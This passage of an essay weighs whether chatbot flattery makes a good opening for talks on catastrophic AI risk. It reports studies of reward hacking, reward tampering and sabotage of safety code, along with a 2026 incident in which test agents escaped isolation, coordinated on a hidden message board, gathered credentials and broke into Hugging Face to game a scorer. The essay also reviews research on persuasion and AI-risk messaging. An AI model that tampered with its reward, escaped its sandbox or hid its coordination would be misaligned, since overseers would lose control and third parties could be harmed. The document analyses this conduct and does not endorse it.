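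Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a decent chance that companies will eventually get chatbot-induced psychosis under control with "various patches and techniques". But they expect other strange behaviour to appear, because they think a patch suppresses the symptom, not the cause.

People who treat chatbot flattery as evidence that developers lack control may be right, but they can't count only the evidence that favours them. If months of failing to fix flattery make it more likely that developers lack control, fixing it must make that less likely. A fix is stronger evidence of control if the model also stops flattering people in situations its developers never thought of, not just in those they trained it on. Researchers can test this, for example by looking for flattery in long conversations after a company has trained it out of short ones.

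### From pleasing people to cheating on tests

Flattery itself may not carry over from chatbots to agents. Developers train agents largely on whether they complete tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and compliments don't affect the test results. But the gap between the score and what developers want could still carry over. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits that gap to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

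*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, published in 2024 by Carson Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, is the study that most directly connects flattery to more serious misconduct. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, starting with simple flattery and moving on to worse kinds of dishonesty. Then they gave it a chance to alter the program that calculated its own reward, which it had never been able to do in training. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A version that had not been trained on these tasks never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering made the tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

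This is useful history, but it doesn't show that flattery normally leads to sabotage. The researchers designed every stage of the series to reward cheating, the tampering was rare, and the model was much less capable than today's.

Anthropic came closer to real conditions in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's actual training programme where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, which is the kind of partial repair that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

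Their critics can cite the same study. The researchers had told the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would start cheating without help. They also found a simple remedy. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour mostly did not spread to other situations. So the risk was real, but developers who knew about it could reduce it considerably.

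### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions.

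METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with Redwood Research, another non-profit, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 700 agents joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had never released.

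The incident is the best evidence so far that agents can act on unwanted aims on a large scale. It also supports the claim about training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating had become more frequent during the run and that training had then reinforced it. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the July tests. As with the flattering chatbot, training had strengthened behaviour that scored well but that nobody wanted, this time in a far more capable system.

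Some agents also stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. This resembled what theorists of catastrophe have long predicted. People who worry about AI takeover often argue that a system with almost any aim will find such things useful.

In other ways, the incident was far from a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI had also run them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and it later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same test. The test encouraged desperate measures because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these. Some agents read the board, decided that the attack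 was wrong and refused to join. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

The evidence also has weaknesses. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms of the outside investigation, restricted it to one week of activity and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. Redwood Research states that the investigators took no payment, but also that their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or the earlier incidents during training. The explanation of what went wrong in training therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

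The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they had not noticed the model lying but were not confident they would have detected it. These limits make the details less certain, but the break-in itself is not in serious doubt, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI did.

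There had been other cases. In May 2026 METR published a report on the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or trying to hide what they had done.

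### Too lazy to take over the world

Some sceptics accept that AI systems will flatter and deceive people, and find this reassuring. Training favours whatever earns a good score for the least effort, so they expect it to produce systems that please whoever is in charge, exaggerate their achievements and cut corners. Such a system would be unlikely to try to take over the world, because that is difficult and risky and there are much easier ways to get a good rating. It might also give a terrorist an impressive plan for a weapon that didn't work.

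The Hugging Face agents only partly fit this description. They tried to cut corners, but they weren't lazy. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that they took greater risks as they put in more effort.

They were also rather inept. They got in each other's way, and many already had the answers they needed before the attack began. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the scorer to check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing. A system can evidently misjudge what it needs and still be skilled enough to break into another company.

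The sceptics' view also allows for a slower kind of disaster. A government that relied on flattering systems could make worse and worse decisions while receiving only reports that things were improving. That might be catastrophic without threatening human survival, so a speaker convinced by this scenario has a case for worrying about catastrophic risk but not yet about extinction.

### Could people stop them?

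The claim that people could not stop such agents has the least evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, people did stop them. OpenAI ended the test runs, notified Hugging Face and locked the main model away.

The best evidence on the other side is how long this took. Agents began leaving messages for each other in May, and one team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize what it meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, but agents had set up another by July 8. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on July 20. The company says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, although the company made this judgement in hindsight.

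Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her judgement is worth taking seriously because she had studied the agents' behaviour closely, but nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover, and the second half might be much harder than the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradual improvement will fail once AI systems are strong enough to defeat humanity. Developers can test their methods only on weaker systems, and those methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Barnett and his co-authors reply that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of system. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and they think AI systems will probably spend time in a similar middle position.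 People can find and correct problems during that period, as they did with cars and planes. Language models have already become much easier to control in this way.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that the argument for doom makes no predictions that anyone could check before it is too late. Millions of people use AI every day, and almost nobody catches it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no existing model could survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by killing them. That could well be true, but if so, models would behave well today whether the theory was right or wrong, and their behaviour still couldn't be used to test it.

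Barnett and his co-authors' view of the existing evidence is now harder to maintain. They wrote in November 2025 that the faults on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, including flattery, were human-like and rare. Flattering a boss and cheating in an exam are human faults, but S.K. notes that human motives don't guarantee safety, since people have committed genocide. As for rarity, more than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, although that setting was unusual. Barnett and his co-authors had themselves named flattery and reward hacking as examples of the most plausible future risks, and eight months later reward hacking led to a break-in at another company.

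None of this proves that people will lose control. The incident fits the middle period that Barnett and his co-authors describe, in which systems resist control for a while before people correct the problem. It also fits the prediction that training will produce aims nobody wanted. The two sides disagree most about whether developers will have enough time between a failure they can recover from and one they can't.

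### What the steps come to

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes it easier to see how much evidence of flattery changes the estimated risk of catastrophe. In the invented example below, a listener estimates the probability of each step, assuming that all the earlier ones hold. She does this before a talk, after hearing about the flattering chatbot, and again after hearing about Hugging Face.

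| Step | Before the talk | After the flattery story | After the Hugging Face story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded approval | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| The chatbot learned something unwanted | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Developers struggled to remove it | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Similar training shapes more capable agents | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agents could act on unwanted aims at scale | 50% | 50% | 80% |
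| People could not stop them | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| All six steps | 1.2% | 2.9% | 6.9% |

The flattery story more than doubles her total, but it can't raise it much more. Even if the story made her certain of everything about the chatbot, the total would be 80% × 50% × 10%, or 4%. For a higher total, she needs evidence about agents and about whether people could stop them.

She might be wrong to leave those later figures unchanged when she hears about flattery. If developers had trouble with a fault this visible, she could reasonably become a little less confident that they would handle a hidden one. But if she already knew that companies release faulty products, the story shouldn't change her mind much.

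The total is also only the chance that this particular argument holds from beginning to end, not her overall probability of an AI catastrophe. Developers might remove flattery in an afternoon and still lose control of an agent later for some other reason, or people might deliberately use AI to cause a disaster.

The final step makes the biggest difference. A listener who accepted every other figure in the last column but put the chance that people fail to stop the agents at 1% would estimate the overall risk at about 0.5%. One who put that chance at 90% would estimate it at about 42%, even though the two could agree completely about what went wrong with the flattering chatbot.

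## What have tests of AI-risk messages found?

Researchers and campaigners have begun testing messages about AI risk on the public. None of the tests found so far used a talk that opens with chatbot flattery. Several used something close to part of one, such as a line about a chatbot that leaves its user confused about reality, or a script that starts with everyday problems and ends with catastrophe.

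### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act on AI, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team, led from the Seismic Foundation, wants to build public pressure for AI regulation. It wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

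The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. A message scores around zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did very well and scored about equally, so the subject seems to work regardless of wording. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

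One message described something close to a known harm of flattery: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, whose other two messages averaged about zero. This is discouraging for a speaker who hopes to replace the comic business plan with a story about delusion. But the message was also a very short story, and stories did worse than plain statements of risk on jobs and children too, so people may have disliked the style rather than the subject.

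A forced choice can only rank messages against each other. Suppose all 18 messages made people more willing to act, with the jobs messages raising willingness by ten points and the extinction messages by six. The extinction messages would still rank last. Similarly, one message would rank first even if none of them had any effect. The method also doesn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Someone could accept that AI might cause extinction and still find unemployment a better reason to sign a petition.

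No one read the messages in sequence either. Opening with flattery is meant to make a later claim about extinction easier to believe, and tests of single messages can't show whether it does. The results suggest only that it is hard to persuade people about extinction in one sentence, which is a reason to build up to it, and that job losses would be a more motivating place to start than a deluded chatbot user.

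Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects. If personal experience matters, flattery would have an advantage, because many listeners have encountered it. But in the team's focus groups, people who cared a lot about their jobs rarely saw AI as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. A familiar example can hold people's attention and still leave them thinking they have to solve the problem themselves.

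### One victim or many

Stories did better in an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short account of one AI danger, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Some accounts described a single victim, while others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

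Every account increased concern, but those with a single victim increased it significantly more. Participants also found them more vivid, and in the team's analysis vividness accounted for the difference. (An analysis of this kind is suggestive only, because the experiment didn't vary vividness separately.)

The most compelling account described a victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was also the only hypothetical one, since the others came from news reports. A speaker can therefore use one person's story to illustrate a danger that hasn't happened yet, instead of using the story of a flattered user.

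The results give some support to opening with a chatbot harm graver than flattery, as long as the example is about a particular person. They don't show whether the concern extends beyond chatbots. Each participant also got only one account, while a speaker who opens with a victim must then persuade the audience of a much larger claim.

### Present problems, then Hugging Face

The closest thing to a test of a whole talk comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about it moment by moment.

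The script began with problems that people already worry about: jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanizing. It then covered future catastrophes, including AI systems that threaten humanity on their own, and ended with proposals for regulation. The researchers expected that starting with familiar problems would make the script more credible when it turned to catastrophe, and speakers who open with chatbot flattery hope for the same effect.

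The argument for taking catastrophe seriously didn't work in the first round. The script relied mainly on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophes that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible.

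If that is right, starting with familiar problems is not enough. Listeners may agree with everything a speaker says about present harms and still doubt the case for catastrophe, because those harms don't show that an AI system could cause one. Flattery has the same weakness, since it doesn't show that a chatbot could do something like break into a computer system.

An informal poll by the research group AI Impacts also suggests that the public treats warnings from authorities as weak evidence. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that an argument from expert opinion did worse than any other at raising people's estimates of the danger. One reader suggested that the argument may have lowered some participants' estimates because it gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts see, while the participants' median estimate was already 11%.

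The focus groups also suggest a problem with using flattery as an example. In the first round, the claim that "AI is making people dumber" had little effect because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, though they were much more willing to believe this about children. Listeners could respond to flattery in the same way, laughing at the man with the terrible business plan without suspecting that a chatbot has ever flattered them.

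Listeners who recognize chatbot flattery may not know what causes it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios involving a fictional chatbot. Most participants knew about faults visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they were often unaware of faults in how companies design and release their products. The study surveyed awareness and did not test any messages. But flattery is visible in a chatbot's answers and its cause lies in training, so listeners will probably miss the cause unless the speaker explains it.

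The focus groups are weak evidence by themselves. Engagious gives no number of participants and no scores, and describes how much the Hugging Face story helped only as "sizable". Focus groups are usually small, and people in them influence one another. The researchers also made several changes between rounds, any of which could have contributed to the better reception. They replaced the executives, replaced the claim about people getting dumber with one about dehumanization, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction.

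In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A speaker who judges a talk by how many listeners favour regulation might therefore conclude that it worked even if nobody accepted its main claim.

### Can one danger crowd out another?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts. One group's headlines were about existential risk, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

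Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also showed an increase of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

The same headlines did not consistently change people's concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people rated AI as slightly more capable of causing these harms. In the second, their ratings of how much the harms would matter if they happened were 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. There was no such difference in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the distraction hypothesis has no consistent support.

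The worry about flattery is the reverse of this hypothesis, that hearing about a small present harm will reduce concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi collected data that could roughly test this, because the group that read about present harms also rated existential risks. Their article plots these ratings for the third experiment but gives no estimate of how they differ from the control group's. The data and code are public, so another researcher could estimate the difference without recruiting new participants.

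Even that estimate would leave the main question open, because the headlines dealt with recognized social problems rather than a comic fault like chatbot flattery, and the people who read them didn't go on to read about catastrophe. The comparison would show how reading about present harms affects people's view of catastrophe when they haven't been given a case for it.

Participants thought existential risks much less likely than present harms, but rated the two about equally significant if they occurred. This result matters more for a speaker. The ten-point scale partly explains it, since someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 can rate the end of humanity only two points higher. But participants could have given present harms a 3. This looks like scope neglect, and the headlines don't seem to explain it, since the control group had read none.

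*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but adds that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Likewise, after a talk that opens with chatbot flattery, every member of a parliamentary committee could have both flattery and catastrophic risk in mind, and the committee could still spend its year on flattery.

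### Catastrophe from the first minute

The case for opening with catastrophe would be stronger if talks that do so were known to work. The most striking figures come from a public event at Harvard in March 2026, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

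Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change, because the median can only move from one range to another. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. More than half of the attendees (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

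Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Fifteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but opening with chatbot flattery is supposed to help newcomers, and these newcomers responded well without it.

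They were unusual newcomers, though. They had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of the 89 agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% agreed with the same statement. An audience at a business conference might need a gentle introduction to extinction that people who come to hear about it don't need.

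Kestin and Soares point out that people who have just heard a speaker argue that something is dangerous may feel pressure to report a higher estimate, even anonymously. The study had no control group. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they disliked the talk, the matched answers make it look more persuasive than it was. Soares gave the talk and co-authored the study. The figures may still be accurate, but they show only that a catastrophe-first talk can be well received by a willing audience.

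A controlled study would have to compare a message with something else. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, came closer to that in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* The experiment used three articles about catastrophic AI risk and a control group. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one began with fear and moved on to hope.

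The frightening article raised people's perception of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk 7 out of 7, the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. But people also found this article less credible, which reduced its effect. The mixed article had the second-largest effect and the hopeful one the third. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them.

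This study provides some of the best available evidence for the claim about trust, since it shows that a message can make people more worried and also seem less believable. However, it measured the credibility of an article, and the effect on a speaker's reputation may be different. The mixed article can't show whether order matters, because no group read the same material with the hope first. Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses, and therefore advises caution about the results. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

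Reading about catastrophe can also change people's general view of AI more than their view of the danger the speaker has in mind. In Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles warning of severe dangers from AI, and answered questions before and after. (This was a side condition in a study of 815 people, most of whom read neutral descriptions of AI.)

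The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real change than no change. Views of AI's overall effect on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor above 147,000. Confidence in safety testing also fell, with a factor of about 37. But the result was inconclusive for the belief that a speaker on existential risk most needs to change, which is whether humans could lose control of AI.

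The result is inconclusive, and the study could have missed a change because the group was small and the questions about losing control differed before and after the reading. Even so, an audience that leaves with a lower opinion of AI may not have accepted the argument about control.

### When the question changes the answer

AI Impacts informally polled about 570 people over four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments and gave a second estimate. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

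Some of the change in people's estimates came from the answer format. People who used a slider changed their answers far more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. People who chose from buttons with ranges gave much lower initial estimates. Two of the buttons were for less than 1% and 1–5%, which may have made small answers seem more acceptable.

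Counterarguments had the largest effect. When AI Impacts listed objections beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates also said they found the argument fairly compelling. Without the objections, estimates rose overall. A hostile question after a talk could therefore change listeners' estimates more than the choice of opening, although the Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and its estimates still rose.

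Among the eleven "arguments" that AI might threaten humanity, the pollsters also included a fake one, which was only a claim that AI could contribute a lot to making music. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. A listener who calls an argument compelling may just be being polite, or may not have followed it.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change, raised estimates of the risk more than arguments about AI as a powerful new agent with its own aims. If that holds up, opening with chatbot flattery may lead to the less persuasive kind of argument. But the average shifts were small, and a paragraph about music performed much like the real arguments, so the ranking could easily change in another poll. The pollsters call their poll small and scrappy.

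### The missing experiment

No study found so far has randomly assigned people to hear the same case for catastrophic AI risk with or without an opening about chatbot flattery. Everything required for such an experiment already exists. It would need four groups, each hearing a talk of the same length from the same speaker.

| Group | What the talk contains |
|---|---|
| Flattery-first | The GPT-4o story, then the case for catastrophic risk |
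| Graver-harm-first | A serious harm involving a chatbot, then the same case |
| Catastrophe-first | The same case, then the GPT-4o story as an illustration |
| Control | A neutral talk about the history of computers |

The flattery-first and catastrophe-first talks contain the same material, apart from a linking sentence or two, so any difference in their effects must come from the order. Comparing the flattery-first and graver-harm-first talks shows whether the mildness of the example matters. The control group shows whether any of the talks has an effect. The researchers should write several versions of each talk and use more than one speaker. Otherwise, a particular joke or speaker could account for the results.

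Each listener would answer questions on four outcomes:

- **Probability.** How likely is an AI catastrophe this century? Half of each group would type a number and half would choose a range, to check that the result doesn't depend on the format.
- **Severity.** How bad would human extinction be, compared with a disaster that killed most people but let humanity recover? Asking for a number of deaths wouldn't work here, because the talk has already given the answer.
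- **Priority.** Where does the risk rank among issues such as healthcare, education and poverty?
- **Trust.** Was the speaker honest and competent, and would the listener sign up to hear the same person again?

The researchers would ask the same questions again a month later, and would also ask what listeners remember. Most of the tests described above measured people within minutes. If exemplification theory is right, the flattery group's answers could drift downwards as listeners forget the argument but remember the funny story.

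The experiment would have to be large, because the differences between openings are probably small. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

> people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The effect size, *d*, is Cohen's *d*. For an effect of 0.1, the top of the fraction is about 15.7 and the bottom is 0.01, so each group needs about 1,570 people and the four groups together need about 6,280. An effect of 0.2 would need about 390 people per group, and an effect of 0.05 would need about 6,280 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

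If listeners' probability estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points. That is nearly twice the average shift that AI Impacts got from showing people an argument. Two talks that make the same argument in a different order could easily differ by less, so 1,570 people per group is probably near the minimum needed.

If 30% of participants don't return for the delayed questions a month later, the researchers must recruit about 2,240 people per group to keep 1,570. Testing three differences between groups instead of one also makes a false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% false-positive limit equally among the three tests raises the requirement to about 2,090 per group, before accounting for dropouts.

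Asking people for their estimate both before and after the talk would reduce the number of participants needed, because researchers could then allow for how worried each person was to start with. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, about 800 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1. But people who have just given a number may stick to it, as most participants in the AI Impacts poll did. Researchers could ask only some participants beforehand and everyone afterwards, then check whether the early question affected the later answers.

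Such an experiment is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third study alone. A null result would also be informative. With 1,570 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two openings is about 0.07 standard deviations. If the flattery-first and catastrophe-first groups gave the same average probability, researchers could be fairly confident that the order changes listeners' estimates by less than about 2 percentage points, under the same assumption about spread. Speakers could then choose between the openings on other grounds.

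## How can a speaker move from flattery to catastrophe and stay credible?

Until someone runs that experiment, speakers have to rely on older research on persuasion. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people respond to claims far from what they already believe, and why they accept such claims from some speakers and not others.

### How far a speaker can go

In 1957 Carl Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif found that people changed their opinions most when a message differed moderately from their own view, and little when it was very close to their view or very far from it. The researchers suggested that each person has a "latitude of acceptance", a range of positions they are willing to consider, and rejects anything well outside it. But in 1960 Philip Zimbardo led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them, and the bigger the disagreement, the further the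 students moved.

In *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) proposed that trust could explain both results. They started from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something conflicts with what they believe. A listener in an audience can't change the speaker's mind, so she can either change her own or decide that he isn't credible. The less she trusts him, the easier it is to dismiss him, especially if his claim is extreme.

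They tested this by having participants rate passages of poetry and then read a favourable opinion of passages they had disliked (Rozenberg Quarterly, *Being Human. Chapter 8*). Some thought the opinion came from T. S. Eliot, and others thought it came from a student at a college with no great reputation. According to Nemecek's summary of the results in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (1985), the credible critic's influence grew as the disagreement went from small to moderate, and did not drop significantly when the disagreement was large. The less credible critic had the most influence when the disagreement was moderate.

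In 1966 Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko tested a wider range of claims, recommending that people sleep anywhere from eight hours a night down to zero. When the adviser was highly credible, people's opinions generally shifted further as the recommended number fell, but the shift shrank sharply at zero hours. Nemecek notes that this drop doesn't appear to be statistically significant. Still, it would be surprising if a sufficiently credible adviser could persuade people not to sleep at all.

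*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014), which models persuasion mathematically, describes opinion change as generally following an inverted U. It grows with the distance between the message and the listener's view, peaks and then falls. Beyond the peak, an extreme claim seems more likely to leave listeners unmoved than to push them the other way. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that experiments looking for such a backlash have not reliably found one. But a listener who protects her opinion by thinking less of the speaker may also reject his next claim, even if she would otherwise have accepted it.

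How extreme a warning about AI sounds depends on its wording. In the AI Impacts poll, participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something close to it was 11%. A speaker who puts the chance at 20% is not far from that estimate, while one who says extinction is nearly certain is about as far from it as possible.

### Why trust affects the choice of route

Suppose we score how seriously a listener takes the danger, from 0 to 100. She starts at 0 and the speaker wants to move her to 80. Each time he makes a claim, she moves part of the way towards it:

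> change in her score = share × (the position he argues for − her current position)

If she trusts him, the share is always one half. If she doubts him, the share is ½ × (1 − gap ÷ 100), so it is close to one half when they nearly agree and shrinks as the gap grows. He has time for two claims.

| What the speaker does | Her final score if she trusts him | Her final score if she doubts him |
|---|---|---|
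| Argues for 80 twice | 60 | 18 |
| Argues for 40, then for 80 | 50 | 23 |
| Says something she already accepts, then argues for 80 | 40 | 8 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a speaker can gain from an intermediate step when listeners doubt him, and can do best by going straight to his main claim when they trust him.

A story about flattery is not an intermediate step in this sense, because a listener who has used a fawning chatbot already agrees that chatbots flatter people, and hearing it again doesn't change her view. The story could still help if it made her trust the speaker more, because a trusted speaker who then argues for 80 gets her to 40 instead of 8. It could also help her understand what comes next. Nobody has tested either effect.

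### Saying what listeners don't expect

A speaker can earn trust by arguing against his own interests. In a 1966 experiment that Nemecek describes, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people arguments from a prosecutor or a convicted mobster for giving law enforcement either more or less power. Both men were more persuasive and seemed more credible when their position went against their interests. When both argued for more power, the mobster did slightly better than the prosecutor, though that difference could have been chance.

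Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken later distinguished two biases that listeners may suspect. A speaker may have a distorted picture of the facts, or he may know the facts and not want to report them honestly. In their 1978 experiment, all participants read the same mayoral candidate's speech about a company's waste. The speech persuaded them more when the candidate's background or his audience had led them to expect him to say something else.

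Someone who warns about AI can attract both suspicions. Listeners may think he has spent too long among people who expect the worst, or that he wants to sell a book. They expect him to say that AI is dangerous, but not that the flattering update was a fairly minor harm, that OpenAI withdrew it within days, or that chatbots also do a lot of good. He can say all of this without weakening an argument about control.

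Surprise helps a speaker only up to a point. When a statement is extremely out of character, people start to doubt that the speaker said it or meant it. Nemecek also found, in an experiment with 183 students, that surprise couldn't fully explain the effect of distance. How far a message was from the students' own opinions still made a difference when he held surprise constant. A speaker who makes generous concessions therefore still has to persuade his audience of the claim about extinction.

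### Putting numbers on uncertainty

An honest speaker also has to admit that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, which might make him sound less competent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust.

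In one experiment, participants read a figure about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some read only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also read either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The sentence reduced trust in the figure and in the people who wrote the report, but the range did not significantly reduce either.

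Across all four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the figure by a Cohen's *d* of 0.15, and an explicit verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 after the verbal warning and hardly at all after a range. The researchers then repeated the test with 1,531 readers of an article on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist.

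*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports that, among 10,519 people reading about COVID-19, a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that 8% to 20% of participants in earlier studies took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, while 25% to 49% took it as a sign of honesty and competence.

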